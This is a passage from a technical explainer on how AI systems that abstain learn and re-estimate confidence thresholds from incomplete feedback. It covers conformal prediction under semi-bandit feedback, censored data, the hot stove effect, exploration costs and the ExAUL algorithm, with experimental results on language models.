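| 10 | 35% | 0.81 | 19% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.94 | 6% | 3% |

At every recalculation, 90% of the known correct answers in the operator's own data are above the threshold. A higher target only delays the loss. With a target of 99%, the system takes about 105 rounds to fall to 35%.

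Pooling the correct answers from all rounds greatly slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If every round has the same number of questions, the share of correct answers released in each round is 90% of the average share in the rounds before it. The share falls to 74% after ten rounds, 59% after 100 and 47% after 1,000. The first round, which had no threshold, still supplies some low-scoring correct answers, but it makes up less and less of the pooled list.

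The threshold instead drifts down to zero under the previous section's correct-only step rule, under which each correct answer counts as a sign that the system is too cautious, whatever its score. The re-estimation rule depends only on where the scores rank in the list. All of them are at or above the current threshold, so the cutoff for their lowest tenth must be too, and a very confident correct answer pushes that cutoff up. The same correct answers can therefore move a system towards answering everything or towards answering nothing, depending on which rule the operator uses.

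The upward drift is harder to recognise as a fault because the answers given become more accurate. An operator who audits only those answers will see the error rate fall from 50% to 10% in ten rounds. By coincidence, the tenth round puts the threshold almost exactly where a 10% risk limit would, but nothing in the rule stops it from rising further.

A similar effect occurs in airline revenue management. Airlines reserve some seats on each flight for passengers who pay the high fare. The number of reserved seats, called the protection level, is usually set at a quantile of estimated high-fare demand. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, study an airline that estimates this demand from past high-fare sales, although some passengers will pay the high fare only when the cheap tickets have sold out. Reserving fewer seats leaves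 more cheap tickets on sale, so high-fare sales fall and the next estimate is lower still. In one example with 100 seats, the best protection level is 95, and the airline's mistaken model would give 70 without updates. Repeatedly updating the model with sales data made the result much worse, as the protection level converged to the worst possible value.

### Why the error rate is free to move

Even with a complete list, the rule would control the wrong quantity for most abstaining systems. It fixes the share of correct answers that the system releases, and wrong answers don't enter the calculation at all. If a system is right on a share a of all questions, and its threshold lets through a share k of the correct answers and w of the wrong ones, then

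selective risk = w(1 − a) / (w(1 − a) + ka)

The rule sets k to 0.9 but does not control a or w. In the running example, a is 0.5 and the threshold of 0.316 lets through 47% of the wrong answers, so the risk is 34%. The rule would give the same threshold to a system that had the same scores for its correct answers but made ten times as many confident mistakes.

Under the harder mix of questions from the first section, a complete list would lead the operator to lower the threshold from 0.32 to about 0.20, because the correct answers now have lower scores. Selective risk would rise from 34% to 54%. Meeting a risk target would require a higher threshold, and meeting a cost target would require no change.

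Keeping a fixed share of the correct answers makes sense when a wrong answer does little harm, such as when a search tool lists documents and the user picks the right one. Much of the research on re-estimated thresholds is about this kind of problem.

### Adaptive conformal inference

In conformal prediction, a system offers a set of candidate answers instead of one. The set contains every candidate that scores above an inclusion threshold, and the aim is a small set that contains the true answer, say, 90% of the time. Conformal researchers call that percentage coverage, but "hit rate" is clearer where coverage also means the share of questions a system answers.

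With a labelled sample, the threshold is the score that 90% of the true answers exceed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adapts this to data that change over time. The method re-estimates the threshold as a quantile of the true answers' recent scores and adjusts the quantile level after each prediction. With a 10% target for misses and a step size γ of 0.005, each hit raises the level by 0.0005, and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which makes the prediction sets larger.

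The steps have the same 1:9 ratio as the step rule for a 10% error rate, and the guarantee follows from a similar argument. After T questions starting from level 0.1, the miss rate is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of its target, for any sequence of data. After 10,000 questions, this bound is 1.8 percentage points. Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, with scores from the previous 1,250 trading days. It performed well for all 12, while a version with a fixed quantile level clearly failed for at least four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

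In this setting the true value always becomes known, because a stock's volatility is public by the end of the day. The list is therefore complete and includes the scores of the values the method missed.

### When the true answer appears only inside the set

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study the case where the list is incomplete. Their learner sees the true answer only if its prediction set contains it. Otherwise, it learns only that the set missed the answer, not what the answer was or how it scored. They call this semi-bandit feedback, after bandit problems in machine learning, where a learner finds out only about the options it tries.

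They tested several methods on three tasks, with a 90% target, 10,000 steps and results averaged over five runs:

- **Images.** A vision model sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and the set contains the plausible classes.
- **Documents.** A retrieval model looks for the passage that answers a question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each question comes with one right passage and 50 irrelevant ones.
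- **Auctions.** A seller looks for the highest reserve price at which an item still sells 90% of the time, but sees only the bids that reach the reserve. The bids come from a simulation based on eBay data.

The greedy rule, which sets the threshold at the estimated 10% point of the scores, failed to reach a 90% hit rate on any of the three tasks. Ge and colleagues attribute this to an estimate that becomes more and more truncated as it loses low scores. This is the feedback loop in the table above, in which each miss removes a low score from the data, which raises the threshold and makes further misses more likely.

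Gibbs and Candès's adaptive conformal inference also fell short on all three tasks when its list was updated only with the true answers that were observed. The method doesn't need a new score at every step, but which steps provide one must not depend on the true answer. Here it did, and the prediction sets swung between too small and too large.

This failure is a little surprising, because Gibbs and Candès's guarantee requires only that the method include every candidate once the quantile level falls below zero, not that the list be accurate. Under semi-bandit feedback, the learner also still knows about every miss. But the guarantee can be weak when the step size γ is small. With γ = 0.001, it allows a miss rate of 19% after 10,000 questions. Ge and colleagues chose γ by grid search, so a small γ may explain the result. An implementation that never fell back on the full set would also explain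 it.

Their own algorithm works as follows for a run of T steps.

1. Start with a threshold so low that the set includes every candidate.
2. After a hit, record the true answer's score. After a miss, record the current threshold in its place.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of recorded scores at or below it, and add a margin of √(ln T / t), where t is the number of steps so far.
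4. Move to the highest threshold at which the share plus the margin is at most 10%. If that is lower than the current threshold, stay put.

Recording each withheld correct answer as if its score equaled the current threshold stops the drift. In the running example, suppose the operator learned each round how many correct answers the system had withheld. At a threshold of 0.316, the second round would bring 450 confirmed answers and a count of 50 withheld ones. The operator would record those 50 at 0.316, where they make up exactly the lowest tenth of the 500, so the threshold would stay the same. The operator never learns their true scores, but only needs to know that they fall below the threshold.

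This reasoning fails once the threshold overshoots its ideal value, because the scores needed to find that value are then hidden. The margin in step 3 is meant to prevent this. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of the estimated shares at all thresholds at once. As long as the current threshold is below the ideal value, substituting it for a hidden score doesn't change the share of scores below the ideal value, so the next threshold will also be below the ideal value. Ge and colleagues prove that the threshold stays below the ideal value throughout the run with probability at least 1 − 2/T. The estimate is unreliable below the current threshold, but this doesn't affect later choices because the threshold is never lowered.

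The margin makes the algorithm slow to start. With T = 10,000, the margin exceeds 10 percentage points for about the first 920 steps, so the set contains every candidate during those steps. The margin is still 3 points at the end, so the algorithm aims for an estimated miss rate of 7%.

Ge and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the total extra loss compared with using the ideal threshold from the beginning:

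regret ≤ K(2 ln T + 4√(T ln T) + 1) + 4φ

Here φ is the largest possible loss, and K measures how quickly the loss changes with the miss rate. The terms in the proof seem to add up to about twice the main term, which would change the constant but not the rate. Regret still grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per question approaches the ideal. The bound is not very informative for runs as short as those tested. If the loss is the distance between the miss rate and 10%, the bound for 10,000 questions is about 1,240, while a system that always included every candidate would have a regret of 1,000. For a million questions, the published bound is 1.5 percentage points per question.

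In the experiments, the algorithm had the lowest regret on every task, reached the 90% target and never set a threshold above the ideal one. The regret comparison favours cautious methods, because it penalised a hit rate one point too low 100 times as heavily as one a point too high. But the greedy rule and adaptive conformal inference missed the 90% target, which doesn't depend on that penalty.

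A simpler method, from *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), also reached the target, though more slowly. It keeps no list and instead moves the threshold after each hit or miss, by steps that shrink over time. For questions from a fixed distribution, they prove that the threshold converges if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, whereas constant steps will keep producing sets that are empty or contain every possible answer, even if only rarely.

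How well the method works depends on the scale of the scores. Ge and colleagues used steps of t^(−0.6), and each hit raises the inclusion threshold by a tenth of a step, so 10,000 hits in a row would raise it by slightly less than 10 units. That is ample for probabilities but may not be enough for auction bids or the raw network outputs they used as scores in the image task.

### What an abstaining system doesn't find out

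The correction depends on knowing how many correct answers the system missed. A user searching for a document can report that it isn't in the list, but when a system replies "I don't know", nobody reports that the withheld answer would have been right.

In the running example with a threshold of 0.316, the system abstains on 316 of every 1,000 questions, and 50 of those abstentions withhold a correct answer. The operator can see how many abstentions there were, but not how many withheld a correct answer. If the operator leaves the abstentions out of the list, the threshold drifts upward again. If the operator records all 316 as misses at the threshold, the threshold stops moving, because they then make up far more than a tenth of the list. A fixed threshold would keep the good result of the first round but couldn't respond to later changes. If the scores were calibrated, the operator could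 estimate the 50 by adding up the scores of the withheld answers, but an operator with calibrated scores has little reason to use this rule.

Statisticians call data censored when the number of hidden values is known and truncated when it isn't. Ge and colleagues' learner has censored scores, while an abstaining system that receives feedback only on correct answers has truncated scores, which contain less information.

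Censored data are of limited use when the value being sought lies in the hidden region. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, examine a shop that uses its past sales to decide how much stock to order. When the shop sells out, it doesn't know how many more customers would have bought something. If its past orders were all too small, more sales records of the same kind can't remove the worst-case error, and the standard statistical method for censored data stopped improving after a few tens of observations. With 50 observations, however, replacing just one with a day on which the shop had enough stock to meet all the demand reduced the worst-case excess cost by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%. The equivalent for an abstaining system is to answer or label a few questions below the threshold (see "Learning when only answered questions are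 checked").

### Data that change, and a target that fits abstention

Ge and colleagues assume that all questions come from one distribution. If the true answers' scores later fell, for instance after a model update, the method could not recover, because it is not allowed to lower the threshold.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, remove the assumption and let an adversary choose each question after seeing everything the learner has done so far. For each question, the learner picks a threshold at random from a grid, giving more weight to those that have done well. A hit reveals the true answer's score, so the learner can compute how every threshold on the grid would have done. After a miss, it can infer only that all higher thresholds would have missed too. Because the results for the lower thresholds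 are unknown, it scores them as misses too, but slightly more favourably than the higher ones.

They prove a bound on how far the long-run miss rate can exceed its target, which shrinks roughly with √(K ln K / T) for K thresholds and T questions. For their ImageNet experiment, with 200 thresholds, 50,000 questions and a 15% target, the bound is more than 35 percentage points. They suspect that it isn't tight, and in the experiment the miss rate approached 15%, even when the scoring function kept changing. Under those changes, the miss rate of Ge and colleagues' algorithm kept falling instead of settling at the target, a sign that it adapted poorly. On a smaller regression task whose inputs shifted partway through, the new method kept its miss rate from exceeding the target but produced larger sets.

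The same approach works for abstention with a different target. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025), users give a thumbs up or down to every answer, and an abstention reveals nothing about the withheld answer. The learner aims to limit selective risk to α, rather than to keep a particular share of the correct answers. Up to a constant factor, its loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and α + 1/√T for an abstention. The loss for abstaining is the same whether or not the withheld answer was right, so the learner doesn't need to know. Each thumbs up or down also applies to every threshold at or below the answer's score, because the system would have given the same answer at all of them.

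These losses are the same as in Chow's rule with an abstention cost slightly above α, so the marginal error at the best fixed threshold is close to α. The system then answers fewer questions than the risk limit allows, as with the cost-based risk guarantee in the first section.

While the system is still learning, the error rate can exceed the target. In a simulated conversation with 15,000 questions and a 10% target, GPT-5.4's error rate among the answers given fell to about 11%, compared with about 19% when it answered everything. In a stream of 60,000 questions, 80% of them from the harder of two benchmarks, the error rate among the answers given was 13.8%.

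Lee and colleagues' method relies on thumbs-down feedback. If users only confirmed correct answers and the learner ignored silence, no answer would count as wrong, and the threshold would fall as it does under the correct-only step rule. If the learner counted silence as an error and users confirmed 30% of correct answers, every answer would seem at least 70% likely to be wrong, and the system would abstain on nearly everything.

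### Weighting the correct answers

Wang and Qiao show that a learner can estimate a quantile without bias from correct answers alone, provided the probability of seeing each one is known. For each question, their learner picks one class at random, with probabilities it sets, and receives feedback only on whether that class was right. If it was, the learner weights the case by 1 divided by the probability of picking that class. Otherwise, the case counts as zero.

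After weighting, each case in every class counts once on average, as it does when confirmations arrive at a known rate. The weighted correct cases can therefore represent all the cases. After each weighted case, the learner adjusts a separate inclusion threshold for each class, in steps whose ratio depends on the target.

In tests with a 95% target on three image benchmarks with 10 to 20 classes, the hit rate for each class approached 95%, both when the learner picked classes uniformly and when it favoured those with high predicted probability. With 20 classes and uniform picks, only one case in 20 produces a usable label, and each such label counts 20 times, so the estimates are noisy.

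The learner can see scores below its thresholds because its pick doesn't depend on the set it offers, so it may pick the right class even when the set leaves that class out. The proof requires every class to have some minimum probability of being picked, since no weight can make up for cases that never appear. An abstaining system with a strict threshold never sees the outcome of a low-scoring answer. Users' confirmations add another problem, because the operator doesn't choose, and usually doesn't know, the probability that a user will respond.

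A learner can also manage without feedback on its own answers. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), the learner either offers a set and receives no feedback, or withholds the set and asks for the true label. It asks at random, on a share T^(−1/3) of the questions, which is about 460 out of 10,000. The regret grows with T^(2/3), faster than the √T of Ge and colleagues, but the guarantee holds for any sequence of questions fixed in advance. Because the labelled questions are chosen at random, their scores include low ones in their true proportion. A few hundred labels can therefore locate the 90% cutoff, while confirmations from above the threshold cannot, however many the learner collects.

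## Learning when only answered questions are checked

When an operator is told whether each answer was correct (see "Working out which outcomes the feedback reveals"), errors can reveal a threshold that is too low. A threshold that is too high is much harder to notice because withheld answers produce no feedback.

Suppose λ = 4, so the right threshold in the running example is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, every 1,000 questions produce 200 answers the system should have withheld, and the feedback shows that about 60 of them are wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, the system withholds 150 answers it should have given. About 131 of these are correct, but none appear in the feedback.

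The operator has some indirect evidence in the second case, because only 2.5% of the answers given are wrong, so a step rule with a 10% risk target can lower the threshold again. This inference works if withheld answers are only slightly worse than those just above the threshold. It fails if the operator judges different kinds of question separately, because the operator can learn little about one topic from answers about another.

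### The hot stove effect

Suppose the operator gives the system a trial of 20 answers on each topic, then lets it continue as long as at least 80% of all its answers on that topic have been right. A topic on which the system is right 87.5% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing the trial. The operator then closes it for good, so no further answers can correct the mistake. A topic with 77.5% accuracy passes about half the time, but the system keeps answering questions on it, so its record eventually falls below 80% and the operator closes it too.

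Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. They show that any process that repeats successful actions becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, so a person or an organisation can seem risk-averse without preferring less risk.

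According to Denrell and March, slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes people stay longer with options that really are poor. The same trade-off applies to the topics. A trial of 100 answers would cut the chance of closing the good topic to about 1%, but a topic on which half the answers are wrong would produce 50 wrong answers before it closed, instead of 10.

Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when people keep sampling the worse-looking option, but less often. If the operator follows the trial with 200 more answers on topics that passed and 20 more on topics that failed, the average estimate for the good topic is about 0.6 percentage points too low. This happens because 20 more answers correct an unlucky start less than 200 correct a lucky one.

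Experiments with people show a modest effect. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, one bag came up three times as often as the other, which led people to associate it with the more common colour. They then chose which bag to draw from for 84 more draws. In one experiment, with 301 participants, drawing one colour lost them points. When losses were rare, participants believed at the end that the bags differed by 7 percentage points on average. When losses were common, the believed difference was 1 percentage point.

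In a similar experiment with gains instead of losses, the final differences were 4 and 2 points, neither clearly different from zero. Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that false beliefs persist more when people are avoiding losses. The gap between 7 points and 4 is small, so this is weak evidence that losses in particular have this effect. The participants also chose the bag they thought worse about 40% of the time, whereas a system with a fixed threshold never answers when its confidence is below that threshold.

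### Lenders and rejected applicants

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) study a lender that keeps refitting its model to the loans it has made and approves everyone whose predicted value is above a cutoff. They prove that this greedy lender may never find the best rule, even if it starts with a random sample of applicants.

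The problem arises when one group of applicants has few features in common with the rest. If the group's true value is only slightly above the cutoff, random variation in the early data can put the estimate below the cutoff. The lender then stops lending to that group, and loans to other applicants don't correct the estimate. Jiang and colleagues point out that this may systematically disadvantage a minority group.

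Lending to everyone for a while and then fixing the rule permanently also works, but more slowly. The lender needs on the order of 1/ε³ decisions to reduce the average loss to ε. The method Jiang and colleagues propose, which accounts for the uncertainty of each prediction and keeps learning, needs on the order of 1/ε². For an average loss of 0.01, that is a million decisions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

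A lender can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid without making the loan. But an abstaining system has usually already produced the answer it withholds. If the log keeps that answer, someone can check it without showing it to the user.

### Three ways to learn about withheld answers

Exploration means deliberately collecting outcomes for questions where the system's confidence is below the threshold. The operator can let the system answer a few randomly chosen questions it would otherwise decline, have a random sample of the withheld answers labelled, or vary the threshold at random. The table shows the points lost with each method for 10,000 questions in the running example, with a threshold of 0.8 and λ = 4. It assumes that checking an answer deducts 1 point, the value of a correct answer.

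| Method | Outcomes from below 0.8 | Wrong answers among them that users see | Cost in points | Cost per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 5% of the declined questions | 400 | 240 | 800 | 2 |
| Have 5% of the withheld answers labelled | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| Draw each threshold at random between 0.7 and 0.9 | 250 | 58 | 83 | 0.33 |

Answering randomly chosen declined questions loses many points because most of them are far below the threshold. An answer with a score of 0.2 loses 3 points on average, compared with a quarter of a point for one at 0.75. The idea is old in machine learning, where it is called apple tasting. The learner accepts some cases it would otherwise reject, with a probability that falls over time. Jiang and colleagues mention a study of spam filtering in which this did worse than a simple greedy strategy, so exploration doesn't always gain more than it loses.

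Random thresholds lose few points because they explore only borderline questions. About half of the 83 points lost comes from giving answers scored below 0.8, and the other half from withholding good answers scored above 0.8 when the system draws a strict threshold. But the operator would never discover that answers scored 0.5 had become reliable, for instance after a model update.

Of the three methods, only labelling exposes no user to extra wrong answers, so it suits medical systems even when experts' time is expensive. The operator can also need fewer labels by choosing which cases to check. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025) consider a hospital that either tests a patient for a disease or predicts the result from symptoms. Their method tests the patients whose predictions are least certain and gradually learns how uncertain a prediction has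 to be to justify a test.

With high probability, the share of all patients misclassified stays below the target throughout. The hospital runs more tests than an ideal rule that knows all the probabilities in advance, but the number of extra tests grows roughly with √T for T patients, so four times as many patients need only about twice as many extra tests. This guarantee requires the probability of disease to follow a logistic model, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum of symptoms into a probability. The hospital never tests the patients it is most confident about, so it relies on the model to estimate its error rate for them.

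### Weighting the explored cases

The labelled cases are an unrepresentative sample of all the questions, because every answer the system gives is checked but withheld answers rarely are. In the running example, the system answers 2,000 of 10,000 questions, gets 1,800 of them right, and abstains on the other 8,000. If the operator has 5% of the withheld answers labelled, about 160 of those 400 are correct. Pooling the two groups without weighting them gives an accuracy of 82%, although the system would be right on only half of the questions if it answered them all.

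Inverse-probability weighting, the principle behind Wang and Qiao's method in the previous section, corrects this. Each labelled case counts 1/π times, where π was its probability of receiving a label:

estimated number of correct answers = sum of 1/π over the labelled answers that are correct

Each answer given has π = 1 and counts once. Each labelled abstention has π = 0.05 and counts 20 times, so the estimate is 1,800 + 160 × 20 = 5,000, which is the correct value.

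The weights remove the bias but don't make up for the small number of labels. Of the 8,000 withheld answers, 1,000 have scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and about 50 of these receive a label. The true accuracy in that band is 75%, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 percentage points. A typical 95% interval runs from 63% to 87%, so an operator with λ = 4 can't tell whether the band is above or below the 80% it needs. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 470 labels from the band, or some 94,000 questions at the same labelling rate.

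An operator with a risk target needs fewer labels. If the threshold moved to 0.7, the system would give 3,000 answers, 2,000 of which already have verdicts. The estimated number of wrong answers would be 200 + 250 = 450, a selective risk of 15%. The standard error would be only 2 points because the uncertain band makes up a third of the answers.

The operator can also label answers in some score ranges more often than in others. Taking 300 of the 400 labels from the band between 0.7 and 0.8 would reduce the standard error for that band to 2.5 points. The remaining 100 labels would have to cover 7,000 questions, so each would represent 70 questions, and a few unusual cases could shift the estimate noticeably.

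The weights also remove the bias that Denrell describes, even if the operator changes the labelling rate in response to earlier results, as long as the log records the actual rate for each question. If reviewers skip the answers that are hardest to check, those answers are less likely to be labelled than the log shows, and the estimate becomes biased in the same way as one based on users' confirmations.

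### What one outcome reveals about other thresholds

An operator comparing many thresholds doesn't need to try each one separately. As the previous section explained, the verdict on an answer applies to every threshold at or below the answer's confidence score. Every higher threshold would have led to an abstention, so the operator knows the result for every threshold. If the system abstains, the operator knows the result only for the thresholds that would also have abstained.

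Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study how to use this information. Their learner chooses among K rules, each of which may answer or abstain on any given question. As in Chow's rule, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a fixed loss c. The paper shows that the obvious approach, keeping an average loss for each rule and updating it whenever the loss is known, can fail badly.

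Suppose abstaining carries a loss of 0.15 and there are two rules. Rule A answers history questions with 10% errors and abstains on chemistry. Rule B answers everything, with 15% errors in history and 5% in chemistry. If the two subjects are equally common, A's average loss is 0.125 per question and B's is 0.10, so B is better. But suppose the first 2,000 questions all happen to be about history. A now looks better, so the learner follows it, and when chemistry questions arrive, the learner abstains and learns nothing about B. B's measured loss therefore reflects only history questions and stays at 0.15.

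Cortes and colleagues found this problem in an extension of UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard family of bandit algorithms. UCB uses an optimistic estimate of each option's value, and the less data there is on an option, the more optimistic the estimate. The learner therefore normally goes back to an option it rejected too early. Here the optimism may not be enough, because each new history question adds to the data on B and makes its biased estimate look more reliable.

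Their first correction lets the outcome of following one rule update the record for another only if the second rule abstains on every question that the first abstains on. For thresholds on a single score, following 0.7 can update the record for 0.8, because any question that scores below 0.7 also scores below 0.8. Following 0.8 cannot update the record for 0.7, even when the system answers. Updating it only then would leave out the questions that score between 0.7 and 0.8, where the 0.7 threshold does worst, and would make that threshold look better than it is.

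This is safe but wastes information when two rules differ on very few questions. Their second algorithm, UCB-GT, also shares outcomes from one rule to another if the first has rarely abstained on questions the second would have answered. When the first does abstain on such a question, the algorithm records a loss of zero for the second, as though it had answered correctly. This optimism makes the learner more likely to try the second rule, the opposite of the hot stove effect. The formula that decides when to share keeps such cases rare. With 2,000 rules and 10,000 questions, as in their experiments, it stops the sharing between two rules after a single case.

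On all ten datasets tested, UCB-GT had lower regret than both the safe version and ordinary UCB, which doesn't share outcomes between rules. On most of them, its regret was close to that of a learner that received the right label even after abstaining. UCB-GT shared outcomes across 1 to 3 million of the 4 million ordered pairs of rules, compared with about 200,000 for the safe version.

### ExAUL, step by step

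UCB-GT assumes that all questions come from one distribution. ExAUL, Lee and colleagues' method from the previous section, allows an adversary to choose each question after seeing everything the system has done so far. The figures below are for 15,000 questions, a 10% risk target and 1,000 possible thresholds between 0 and 1.

1. **Draw a threshold.** Every threshold starts with the same weight. For each question, the system draws one with probability proportional to its weight, and answers if the score is at or above it.
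2. **Calculate the loss.** With T questions, a target of α and w = √T, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, w/(1 + w) for a wrong one and (1 + wα)/(1 + w) for an abstention. Here these are 0, 0.992 and 0.107.
3. **Share it.** After an answer, the same loss applies to every threshold at or below the score. After an abstention, it applies to every threshold above the score.
4. **Weight it by probability.** The system divides the loss by the total probability of the thresholds that share it, plus a small constant of about 0.011 that prevents extreme values.
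5. **Update the weights.** The system multiplies each of those thresholds' weights by e^(−η × weighted loss), where η is about 0.021.

Suppose a question has a score of 0.7, and the thresholds low enough for the system to answer it hold 10% of the total weight. If the system draws one of them and the answer is wrong, the weighted loss is about 9, and each of those thresholds loses 17% of its weight. If the answer is correct, no weight changes. If the system abstains, which happens 90% of the time, the higher thresholds each lose about 0.25% of their weight.

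So the abstentions create the pressure to answer more, because each one counts as a small loss. This keeps the threshold from getting stuck above every score, as it can under a step rule. If the thresholds low enough to answer anything held only 1% of the weight, their weight would catch up with the rest after about 2,000 questions, as long as the few answers given in the meantime were correct.

When the system answers, the third step does not use the losses of thresholds above the score, which are known because those thresholds would have abstained. Cortes and colleagues use these losses in their algorithm for adversarial questions. Its expected regret is then at most about 460, compared with a bound of about 1,370 for ExAUL. ExAUL's analysis also covers an adversary that adapts to the system's earlier choices and gives a bound that holds with high probability.

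### From regret to selective risk

Regret here is how much worse the system does than the best single threshold in hindsight. A bound on regret doesn't directly limit the error rate, so Lee and colleagues prove a formula that converts it into a bound on the error rate. The main idea is to compare the system with a threshold that always abstains.

Multiply all the losses by 1 + w to simplify them. An abstention then costs 1 + wα, a wrong answer w and a correct answer 0. If the system gives N answers and W of them are wrong, its total loss exceeds that of always abstaining by

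w(W − αN) − N

This can't be more than (1 + w) times the regret, because the best threshold does at least as well as always abstaining. Rearranging gives

W − αN ≤ N/w + (1 + 1/w) × regret

The left side is the number of wrong answers beyond what the target allows. The regret itself is at most

4√(T ln K) + (1 + √(T / ln K)) ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where K is the number of thresholds. Without the sharing in step 3, the main term would be about 22 times larger for 1,000 thresholds.

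For 15,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the regret bound is about 1,460. If the system answered every question, the formula would limit selective risk to about 20.6%. GPT-5.4, the model in Lee and colleagues' simulated conversation, gets about 19% wrong when it answers everything, so the guarantee adds nothing for 15,000 questions. Bringing the limit within one percentage point of the target takes about 1.7 million questions at full coverage and about 37 million at 20% coverage, because the same number of excess errors is then spread over fewer answers.

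### Results with language models

ExAUL does far better in practice than its bound guarantees, with an error rate of about 11% in the simulated conversation. In that test, one model asked questions about a passage and occasionally switched to a new passage, GPT-5.4 answered, and a third model judged the answers.

A test with a 20% target on 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions, clearly shows the benefit of sharing. The table gives the proportion of answers that were wrong.

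| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Same algorithm without sharing | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini choose the questions, with instructions to make the system fail. The model had access to which questions the system had answered and whether the answers were right. At first it asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more. It then mixed hard questions on which the system was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The final selective risk was still below the 20% target. This opponent had no access to the algorithm or the confidence scores, so it was much weaker than the adversary in the proof.

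The method did less well on long mixtures of two benchmarks. These are the results for 60,000 questions drawn at random from Natural Questions and the easier TriviaQA, with a 10% target.

| Share from Natural Questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions rather than a failure of the learner, because the error rate within each benchmark hardly changed with the mixture (16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA). But a risk target is supposed to make the system stricter when the questions get harder, and here it didn't make it strict enough.

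For GPT-5.4, a likely reason is the confidence score, which measures how well five sampled answers agree. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of the answers had the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. The system has to accept all of these tied answers or none. When Lee and colleagues set a target below 14.8% for that benchmark alone, the method moved towards abstaining on every question. Its measured risk still stayed above the target because it had answered only a few questions, many of them during the learning period.

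### Learning the answers from censored labels

All these methods adjust a threshold for a system that already has answers. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) ask whether a learner can also learn what to answer if it sees the correct label only when it answers. They call such labels censored.

In this setting, the right answer to every question follows one fixed rule from a known family, without noise. Some questions are drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner can abstain on inserted questions without penalty, but it doesn't know which ones they are. It aims to give few wrong answers and to rarely abstain on randomly drawn questions.

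For any s between 0 and 1/3, their algorithm gives at most about T^(3s) wrong answers over T questions. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary questions is at most about

d^(10/3) · (ln T)^(7/3) · T^(1−s)

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is. It is 1 for a single cutoff on a line. These bounds hold if the adversary chooses its questions in advance. With s = 1/4, both grow with T^(3/4), apart from the logarithm, so both become a vanishing share of all questions. With full labels the rates in T are the same, and only the dependence on d and the logarithm improves slightly. Missing labels after abstentions therefore needn't make learning fundamentally slower.

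The algorithm guesses the missing labels. It runs a separate learner for every possible guess about which early questions are ordinary and what the labels are at the few points where a learner needs to update. One of these learners has every guess right. The algorithm combines the learners' predictions and ignores any learner that has made too many observed mistakes.

There are far too many learners for any computer to run, and the bound on abstentions is very loose. Even for d = 1 and ignoring constants, the bound falls below the total number of questions only after about 100 trillion questions. The result shows that such learning is possible but doesn't offer a practical method.

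Yu and Blanchard also prove that, for some families with d = 1 and any s between 0 and 1, an adversary can force any learner to make, on average, at least T^s/32 wrong answers or T^(1−s)/2 abstentions on ordinary questions. With a million questions and s = 1/2, that means at least 31 wrong answers or 500 unnecessary abstentions. This trade-off remains even if the learner sees every label.

### Gaps in adversarial guarantees

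ExAUL's guarantee holds against an adversary and doesn't assume a fixed distribution, but it limits only the total number of excess errors over the whole run. Good results for some questions or months can therefore offset bad ones elsewhere. A system that never answers also satisfies the bound. An operator who cares about particular groups or periods has to measure results for them separately, as part of the routine monitoring described in "Checking and repairing a threshold in use".

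The protection also requires a random threshold, because an adaptive adversary can defeat any learner whose next choice it can predict. The adversary must not see the current draw before it chooses the question. As a result, one person may get an answer while another who asks the same question on the same day gets an abstention. That may be acceptable in a trivia app, but a hospital would find it hard to justify to the patient who got no answer.

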